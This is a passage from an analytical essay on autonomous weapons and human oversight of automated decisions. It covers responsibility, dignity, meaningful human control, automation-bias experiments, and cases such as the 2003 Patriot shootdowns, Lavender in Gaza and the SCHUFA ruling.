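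An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would risk punishing someone for something they could not control. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. He grants that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were more like artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts that some shells will miss.

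Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers to argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the killings they carry out. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same example against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, armed abducted children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent is negligent, like giving a learner driver the car keys and staying at home. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches a weapon whose judgment is doubtful is responsible for what it does.

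That reply works well when the launch was reckless, but less well when the weapon kills half as many civilians as human crews do, because the officer who chose it decided sensibly. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some of the weapon's killings, and argue that society already tolerates this elsewhere. If engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths are nobody's fault. The maker of a valuable malaria drug may owe compensation to the few patients it causes to hallucinate, yet deserve no blame for selling it.

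Sparrow had anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that accidents happen in war for which nobody can justly be held responsible, but objected to weapons that by their nature make such cases typical. The disagreement depends on how much a commander has to know to be held responsible. The army in the thought experiment can predict that about 100 civilians will die, but not which ones. Matthias denied that such statistics solve the problem, because they guarantee nothing about a particular case. But an artillery officer also knows only how widely the shells scatter, and we still hold that officer responsible for firing them.

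One possible difference is that a shell misses by chance, while Sparrow's aircraft chose to bomb the surrendering soldiers. This matters only if the aircraft really makes choices. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow's example of children is a fair answer, since a ten-year-old can decide to do something without being fully responsible for it.

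### Assigning responsibility in advance

Armies could also decide who is responsible for an autonomous weapon before deploying it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. Heyns considered requiring armies to assign responsibility in advance if they use autonomous weapons, along with requiring recording devices and a review of every lethal attack.

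*Meaningful human command* describes a procedure modelled on advance directives, in which patients specify their future medical care. Before a mission, commanders would watch the system in simulation, slowed enough for a person to follow each decision. They would then sign a directive stating what the system may do. Watching the simulations would give them some of the knowledge that Matthias thought responsibility requires, at least for the situations simulated.

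An officer's signature ensures that there is someone to put on trial, but it doesn't make that person guilty. Criminal law usually requires knowledge or intention, so a court might acquit an officer who had neither. Convicting the officer anyway would create what some writers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. Compensation is easier to arrange because civil law can require payment without fault. A state could promise to investigate every death, explain it to the family and pay them. Sparrow thinks that relatives are also owed the name of a responsible person and that person's reasons.

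### Who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether an autonomous weapon distributes risk fairly. They set two conditions. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and it must be as low as technology allows. A weapon that kills half as many civilians as an all-human army would seems to pass the first condition, but it fails the second if the army could feasibly build one that kills only a quarter as many.

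A policy that leads to fewer deaths in total can also distribute risk unfairly. Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 of them will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 deaths. Another leaves 11, but makes the risk five times as high for a million people. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy because nobody could justify it to that million.

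The same thing could happen with the weapon. Suppose that human crews would kill 20 farmers and 180 other civilians, while the weapon, which sometimes mistakes farm tools for rifles, would kill 60 farmers and 40 others. The weapon would halve the total deaths but triple the risk to farmers, who could reasonably object. Before accepting the weapon on these grounds, an army would need separate figures for each group the weapon might endanger.

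If the weapon passed that test too, the argument from responsibility would not be strong enough to rule it out. Insisting on human crews would mean accepting 100 more deaths so that someone could answer for each death, and investigators often fail to identify a culprit when human crews kill civilians. The argument still supports making named officers and the state answerable for the decision to use the weapon.

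### Dignity

Defenders of the argument from dignity would reject the weapon even if an army solved every problem of responsibility. Their premises are:

1. A killing respects the victim's dignity only if someone who understands what it means to take a life has decided on it.
2. A machine does not understand this.
3. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, no person has made that decision.

Heyns described the view that a human must decide to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each life lost. He wrote that machines lack both "morality and mortality". He called the issue overriding because, if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify letting them do so, even if they save lives on average. The principle protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

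Asaro wanted a treaty to require that every use of lethal force follow an informed and considered decision by an accountable person with enough time, training and information. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that Human Rights Watch and some governments have also appealed to dignity. Kahn (2022) calls the resulting position "Prohibitionism".

An anti-personnel landmine kills whoever steps on it, and nobody has decided that this particular person should die. Defenders of the dignity argument accept the comparison with autonomous weapons. Asaro calls mines their precursors, and Heyns gives the lack of a human decision as one of the reasons for banning mines. But mines also go on killing civilians long after a war, which was another good reason for the ban. States also left anti-vehicle mines legal, although vehicles have people in them.

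The argument from dignity is harder to apply to artillery, because a crew that shells a position 20 kilometres away may know nothing about the people there. If dignity requires a decision about each person, much of ordinary warfare violates it. If a decision to attack the position is enough, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon there also meets the requirement. *Robots and Respect* (2016) argues on similar grounds that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

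The two cases still differ in degree, because the artillery officer chooses one place and time, while a weapon that searches a province for a week may kill people nobody had in mind, even as a group. This suggests limiting the area and duration of autonomous attacks, but it doesn't support banning them all.

A human soldier could kill without ever having felt anything for his victims. If the first premise requires the killer to truly understand what killing means, this soldier's victims suffer the same indignity as a machine's, and an army would have to screen its soldiers for remorse. If the premise requires only that the killer be human, it is hard to see what the victim gains.

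Amoroso and Tamburrini report a version of the argument that handles this case better. A person facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the other side's humanity, because the design rules this out for everyone in advance. An appeal to the remorseless soldier would also fail, but an appeal to the next soldier might succeed. So the victim's complaint is partly about losing a chance of mercy. How good that chance is with real soldiers is an empirical question, and a weapon that holds its fire more often than soldiers do might give the person a better chance of survival.

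*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons also dehumanize the people who use them, by making killing a technical routine and weakening moral restraint. This would harm the army and its society, and could happen even if the victims were no worse off.

The weapon that kills half as many civilians raises a further difficulty, because the complaint about dignity applies mainly to the enemy soldiers it selects, while the 100 people it spares are civilians. An army that obeys the law kills civilians only by mistake or as a side effect of attacking something else. Human crews may accept that risk, but they do not select those civilians for death. Defenders of a ban would have to argue that how the soldiers die matters more than whether the 100 civilians live.

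Some people would accept 100 deaths to uphold this principle, just as some reject torture even when it would save lives. But the principle needs strong support to justify those deaths, and it is unclear why it should prohibit an autonomous weapon but permit artillery. Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise it.

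### Judgment

The argument from judgment is about what the decision involves:

1. Some decisions require a person to weigh values or show mercy in ways that nobody can reduce to rules.
2. Machines can only follow rules.

If both premises are true, a machine cannot make such decisions properly. The standard example is proportionality, the law's ban on excessive civilian harm. Suppose destroying a bridge would delay an enemy column by six hours and probably kill three civilians in a nearby house. The law has no formula for weighing hours against lives, and the value of the delay depends on what else is happening that day. Heyns notes that lawyers interpret the rule using ideas such as common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do.

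Distinguishing fighters from civilians can also take judgment, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. According to the Red Cross guidance that Asaro summarizes, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A man shooting from his window would lose his protection if he were attacking a patrol but keep it if he were defending his family from looters, even if his movements were the same.

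These cases are a serious problem for an ethical governor made of written rules, but much less so for systems that learn from examples. Matthias had already observed that neural networks can learn to make distinctions that their trainers cannot express as an algorithm. So the second premise is false, at least if "rules" means instructions that a person could write down. This kind of learning makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for what a machine does, but it also makes the machine better at judgments that nobody can codify.

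Suppose ten experienced commanders review 1,000 past attacks, and any two of them agree about proportionality in 80% of the cases. If a machine reviews the same attacks and also agrees with each commander 80% of the time, then by this measure it judges as well as another commander would. It could still misjudge a situation unlike those 1,000, but so could a commander. That objection is about reliability.

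A machine that agrees with people may also copy their shared mistakes. A weapon that kills half as many civilians as human crews do might aim better, notice more, or give civilian lives more weight. In the last case, somebody has to decide whether the new weight is right, and that decision affects thousands of attacks at once. Heyns reports a suggestion that commanders should at first keep judging proportionality themselves and leave other parts of an attack to the machine. Even if the machine handled the whole attack, people would still have to choose what it should value.

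The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a different objection, which *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also disputes. They argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing, so greater accuracy would not answer the objection. But a person's reasons matter most when we judge that person's character, and sparing a civilian saves a life whether a machine or a conscientious soldier does it.

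Soldiers can show mercy that no rule requires. The law allows them to shoot an enemy who is asleep or washing in a river, but some choose not to. Heyns feared that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never do more than that. However, an army could program a weapon to hold its fire in such cases, and the weapon might do so more consistently than frightened soldiers. Some would deny that this is real mercy, but it would still spare the enemy's life.

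A more serious problem is that the army could remove this restraint with one software update, but it cannot change the consciences of 10,000 soldiers overnight. Heyns mentions the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. A government that wants to massacre its own citizens needs people to do it, and some of them may refuse. The weapon's good record does not measure the value of this check, because it comes from an army that was trying to spare civilians. Greater accuracy would make the weapon more useful to a government that wanted to kill them. The possibility of refusal seems a better reason for keeping people involved than the claim that machines cannot judge, although a weapon designed to refuse unlawful orders could partly address this concern.

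### Meaningful human control

Much of the debate about these arguments, including the talks in Geneva, now centres on meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to give the phrase a precise meaning. They began with a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, it holds that people control an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and if that way of deciding responds to reasons. People can therefore be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and they set two necessary conditions:

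- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Tracing an outcome to someone who worked on the project is not enough to establish human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that a person who causes an outcome still lacks control if they do not have the capacity to respond properly or cannot appreciate what the system can do.

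In the earlier example, a commander releases a drone to attack enemy vehicles in a stretch of desert for an hour, but does not want to harm civilians. If the drone breaks off its attack when a bus full of refugees drives into the area, it has tracked both the commander's reasons and the change in the facts. If the commander was trained, understood the drone's limits and chose the area and the hour, investigators can also trace the attack to a responsible person. Both conditions can hold even if nobody approved or watched the individual shots.

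A person can approve every shot without having meaningful control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes a statement by the US delegation to the weapons talks, which pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment. The delegation added that people can also put their judgment into effect through automation.

Sparrow's aircraft fails the tracking condition because it bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons that its commander does not share. Requiring meaningful human control would therefore keep it on the ground, and nobody would have to look for a culprit afterwards. This requirement answers the argument from responsibility better than a "blank check", in which someone accepts responsibility in advance, but it does not satisfy Asaro, who wants a considered human decision about every attack.

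van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, take a position between the two. They hold that people must make all the moral decisions, but that machines may carry out decisions people made earlier. A guided torpedo fits this description, because its crew chose the target before launch. It is less clear whether a naval mine does if it explodes when it recognizes the sound of a certain type of ship, or an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They find no sharp boundary. Deciding early gives people more time to think, but they know less about the situation in which the machine will act.

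Engineers have found meaningful human control hard to apply. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, says the concept offers too little explicit guidance and that attempts to put it into practice have diverged. For driverless cars, researchers have tried to score how much control each person involved can exert. They also distinguish a driver's immediate reasons from the more distant reasons of designers, regulators and society. These reasons can conflict, as when a passenger is in a hurry and the city wants slower traffic. The tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, does not by itself specify whose reasons the car should follow. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in current accounts of the concept.

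Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest making the idea of human control over weapons more concrete with rules that match the type of control to the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. Under such rules, a system that defends a ship against missiles in the open sea might need only a person who can stop it, while one that attacks people in a city might need a person's approval for each target.

Tracking would be hard to test even with perfect definitions, because it depends on what a system would do if the facts changed, including in ways nobody has thought of. A weapon could kill half as many civilians as human crews on average and still fire on someone waving a white flag, so a good record does not prove it is under meaningful human control. Investigators would have to change the relevant facts one at a time, for example by adding a white flag to a scene, and check whether the weapon's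 behaviour changes.

### Courts, hospitals and benefit offices

Greater accuracy weakens the claim that machines can't follow the law, and most of the argument from judgment. It does not affect the argument from dignity, which is supposed to hold at any level of performance. The argument from responsibility depends more on how predictable a machine is, and on what institutions do when it fails, than on its accuracy. A state can name a responsible officer and compensate victims however accurate the machine is, but an accurate machine that keeps changing itself may be harder to answer for than a less accurate one that doesn't.

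Outside war, the argument from dignity applies best to criminal sentencing. Even if software could halve the number of unjustly long sentences, there would still be a reason to keep a human judge, because a sentence also expresses a community's condemnation of a person, who should be able to reply to someone who can understand the reply. Heyns observed that legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence, which shows how much weight they give to personal contact. The comparison with artillery does not apply here, because courts already consider each defendant individually. The software might still advise a judge on how similar cases ended. Amoroso and Tamburrini also distinguish demanding tasks, such as assessing evidence, from routine ones, such as issuing payment orders based on electronic invoices. The argument from dignity does not require a human judge to issue such orders.

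In medicine, dignity gives little reason to prefer a less accurate human diagnosis, because patients mainly want the right answer. Matthias discussed a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each result would make the program useless where patients need it. Its designers made it err on the side of false alarms, which frighten patients and cost them money, and Matthias thought nobody could fairly be blamed for these. A hospital can still explain the risk beforehand and insure against it. The argument from judgment applies better to choices that depend on values, such as whether another round of chemotherapy is worth its side effects, though the patient, rather than the doctor, should usually make those choices.

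Welfare offices make both kinds of decision. Comparing a claimant's income with a legal limit takes little judgment, but deciding whether to forgive a debt caused by an honest mistake may call for mercy. Responsibility is easier to arrange than in war, because an agency can agree in advance to correct its software's errors and repay what people lost. Prompt repayment undoes much of the harm, though not for a family that has already lost its home. Dignity is a reason to explain decisions to claimants and have a person listen to them, but it doesn't require an official to make every calculation. If the software made half as many mistakes as the staff, the agency could let it handle routine claims and give the staff more time to hear people who object.

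## When a human approval is a decision in name only

An official who signs a refusal letter drafted by software may have thought about the case or may only have clicked a button, and the letter looks the same either way. The argument from reserved decisions depends on the official having thought about the case, because its second premise is that a supervisor's approval really is a human decision.

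### Four conditions for a real decision

An approval is a real decision only if the person would probably have refused a bad proposal. The person therefore needs at least:

1. time to consider the case;
2. information about it that does not come from the machine;
3. the competence to judge it;
4. the authority to refuse without penalty.

A loan officer who sees only a score can disagree with it only by guessing. Even a well-trained officer who has the applicant's bank statements and ten minutes to review them may accept the software's every recommendation if the manager demands a written defence each time the officer overrules it.

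A decision can meet the conditions and still be wrong. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the person approving a decision has actually considered it. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Staff had little time, and some feared trouble with their superiors. This suggests rubber-stamping, but careful staff would also make few changes if the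 profiles were rarely wrong.

Suppose software makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 proposals. A careful reviewer who catches nine of them approves 991 proposals, and one who reads nothing approves all 1,000. Their approval rates are almost the same, so telling them apart requires checking what they do when the software is wrong.

### What people do with wrong advice

Experimenters can make a machine's advice wrong on purpose. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

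Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched in about 20% of cases, those with a moderate amount in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include cases where the advice was good as well as cases where it was bad, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

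The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than chance. Some of this reliance may have been sensible, because someone who is guessing has a good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training". But a supervisor who can only guess isn't making much of a decision either.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier participants, who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, according to a statistical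 model that adjusted for practice scores and other differences.

The cadets also gave more weight to a better-tested adviser, changing their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a thoroughly tested one and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' training may explain this, but cadets differ from civilians in many other ways, so the study can't confirm it. Nothing was at stake in either experiment, and the advice came from a script instead of a working AI.

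Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is weak evidence that distrust is a bigger problem than excessive trust, because the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

Professionals can do much worse than the cadets. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%. The radiologists were competent and had the image in front of them, so the first three conditions do not guarantee that people will use the independent information they have.

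In a 2025 randomized trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with access to advice from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Half could consult correct advice throughout, while the other half could consult advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 23 points on each of those. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the mistakes of a newer, more accurate model could be harder to catch. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

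Keeping a real human decision in the process gets harder as machines improve. A reviewer who has seen 5,000 correct proposals in a row has learned that checking is a waste of time, and is usually right. People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one may come to the same conclusion.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and a person approved the launch.

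The British inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, makes it possible to check the four conditions:

- The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.
- They had little independent information. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, probably because of a fault. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic.
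- Their training had concentrated on recognizing threats in general, not on spotting false alarms.
- They were free to hold their fire, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

The crew nominally made a decision, but they had almost nothing to base it on except the classification they were supposed to be judging. The investigators found that the system's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad. They also thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course if the crew had waited.

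The rarity of real attacks might have made the Patriot crews more suspicious. According to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of the targets would then be friendly aircraft if a crew fired at every alarm.

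On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Paul Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired without anyone approving the shot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by the Army's habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Commanders had decided to use those settings long before either aircraft took off.

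### Lavender

The most disputed case is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man, and called human staff a "rubber stamp". The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong but did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence.

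In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how such a system could work. The system starts with data about a few confirmed militants and calculates how closely everyone else resembles them, using phone records, movements, payments and family ties. Each person gets a score from 1 to 100, and those above a threshold become potential targets. Because the score only measures resemblance, a militant's brother, or a rescue worker who travels to the same places, might score highly without being a militant.

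If the officers' account is accurate, the check fails at least two of the four conditions. At twenty seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the error rate were 10%, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is male catches the error when the system has marked a woman, but misses every man wrongly marked as a militant.

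The Israeli military rejects this account. In its 2024 response to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and denied using AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It repeated much of this in October 2026 in reply to a documentary about its targeting, stating that AI "has never independently selected targets" (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). It added that the intelligence staff in the film usually knew only the early stages of a longer process.

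Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that a full check would require access to the military's systems. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the system's use instead reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

Still, the two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. The military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, and an army can have good directives that busy officers ignore. The later stages of approval would help only if someone there rechecked whether the target was a militant. If a commander carefully estimates how many neighbours a bomb will kill but takes the target's identity from the list, the commander has made a real decision only about the neighbours.

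If there was a threshold, the person who set it made a real decision. Lowering it from, say, 90 to 80 would add everyone who scored in the eighties, on weaker evidence. That person could take days to decide, look at error rates and ask for advice. This would satisfy the conditions far better than a 20-second check, but it would be one decision about thousands of people and would not satisfy those who think a human should decide on each killing.

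Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that approving strikes one at a time made mass bombing look like thousands of lawful decisions. He notes that the army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about one every three and a half minutes. That pace does not by itself prove that the checks were hasty, since a hundred analysts working eight hours a day could have spent nearly two hours on each target. His broader point still holds, because even a careful reviewer of one strike does not see the total.

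### When a credit score is the decision

The Israeli military's defence is that its software supplies information and people decide. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, used a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023.

A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the report. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and a general description of its method but kept the details secret, and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. If that was right, SCHUFA was not bound by the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions.

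According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it was clear that refusing credit is serious enough for those limits to apply and that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. The difficult question was whether a score is a decision. The court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The European Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract, as quoted in PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*. Otherwise there would be a loophole, because the lender couldn't explain the score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it because it hadn't refused the loan.

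The court did not say what counts as "strongly". Suppose two banks each receive 100 applicants with low scores. One refuses 97 of them, and the other looks at savings and salaries and refuses 60. The score has probably decided the matter at the first bank and not at the second, though a careful bank might also refuse 97 if people with low scores usually have debts that would worry any loan officer. A better test than comparing refusal rates would be to give loan officers some applications with low scores and excellent finances, and see whether they approve the loans.

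The judgment's contribution is to make what actually determines the outcome relevant, rather than only who formally calculates and who signs. It does not apply to armies, and it does not ban credit scoring, which the GDPR's exceptions may still permit.

### Rules that protect the machine

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that such policies are worse than useless because they also legitimize algorithms that governments should not be using.

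A welfare agency that would never let software with a high error rate accuse people of fraud on its own might still buy that software if an official had to approve each accusation. When a false accusation comes to light, the vendor can say the software only gave advice, and the agency can say it had a safeguard. If no official had been involved, someone would have had to defend the software's error rate.

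Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. These reviewers could also end up approving systems without real scrutiny. But they would have months rather than seconds to decide and, unlike a caseworker, could reject the whole system.

Human oversight sometimes works, and Green's evidence doesn't show otherwise. West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, and a reviewer who catches half of an agency's false accusations spares many people. The evidence supports the rule that nobody should count a human check as a safeguard until someone has measured how well it works.

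When the check fails, the person who performed it is an obvious target for blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the technology and its makers are protected at the expense of the nearest human operator, who may have had little control.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. When an indicator light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Early explanations stressed operator error. The operators did make the wrong choice, but they had no direct way to see whether the valve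 was open.

Blame does not always fall this way. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, and it mainly criticized the system, the training and the procedures. Elish's idea is best understood as a warning of what can happen when an organization gives someone formal authority without the means to use it. It also explains why some organizations might want a human in the loop even if that person improves nothing.

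### Making approvals count

Defenders of supervision can accept much of this and reply that organizations should design the approval better, for example by changing the interface. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before they saw or accepted an AI's suggestion, such as by giving their own answer first. In their experiment with 199 participants, people who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw an explanation alongside the advice. Participants also liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its software by user satisfaction might remove them. Answering first doesn't always prevent the error, either. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and the civilians still switched to wrong AI advice about 18% of the time.

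An agency can test reviewers directly by planting errors for them to find. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check. If an agency plants 50 bad proposals among the 1,000 in the earlier example, the careful reviewer should catch about 45 and the careless one none, a difference that the approval rates did not show. For a reviewer who catches 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 78% to 97%.

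Planting errors may also keep people alert. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people doing a laboratory version of baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Two years later they reported that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. However, an agency can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. An army would also need a reliable way to stop a planted target from reaching a pilot.

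The strongest evidence is for giving people fewer and harder cases. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues compared standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with screening in which an AI first estimated the risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the AI. In the results published in 2023, radiologists using the AI did 44% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard screening. A person still looked at every image, but had more time for the difficult ones.

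This works only if the machine can identify the difficult cases, and a case it gets wrong with high confidence will be classed as easy. An agency can limit that risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of the easy cases. It would also have to avoid cutting staff because of the time saved, since the remaining reviewers would be as rushed as before.

Liability could give institutions a reason to do all this. Suppose a proper review costs an agency €20 more per case and prevents one extra mistake in 200, and each mistake costs the victim €10,000. The review prevents an average of €50 of harm per case, so it is worth doing. But an agency that never pays for its mistakes saves €20 per case by skipping it. If the agency had to compensate every victim in full, skipping the review would lose it an average of €30 per case.

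There is little direct evidence of how well this works. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how a car drives itself and makes a company responsible instead, but it is too new to have produced results. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients using a crude automated calculation of their incomes. It had been running for about four years when the government agreed in 2020 to refund about A$720 million of that money. Liability works faster when victims know what happened to them and can afford to sue, which is rarely true of people on benefits and almost never true of people in a war zone.

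## Taking over from a machine at short notice

A person who takes over a moving car or aircraft has to act before it hits something, whereas an official who needs more time to review a case can often leave it until tomorrow. The ability to take over is therefore a reason for human supervision only if people can control the machine well in the time available.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while its driver reads messages on a phone. The car detects a crashed truck in its lane and sounds an alarm. The driver has to notice the alarm, look at the road, and understand that the truck is blocking the lane and another car is coming up on the left. The driver must then choose between braking and changing lanes, put down the phone, and act. Finally, the driver must stabilise the car, which may be swerving or slowing sharply.

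Takeover time runs from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering, so it ends before the last step. Takeover quality is how safely the driver handles the car from then on, for example how hard the car brakes and how close it comes to the truck. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment when it is too late to act. Experimenters usually measure it up to the moment when the car would reach the obstacle at its current speed. This slightly overstates the budget, because a driver who waits until then to brake will crash.

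At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres per second. If the alarm sounds 7 seconds before the car would reach a stationary truck, the truck is 253 metres away. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond covers about 98 metres before braking, which leaves 155 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 130 metres, so the car stops about 25 metres from the truck. A driver who takes 5 seconds to respond starts braking only 72 metres from the truck and hits it at about 87 km/h.

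### How long drivers take

The figure of 2.7 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a review of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times under different conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had little reason to hurry.

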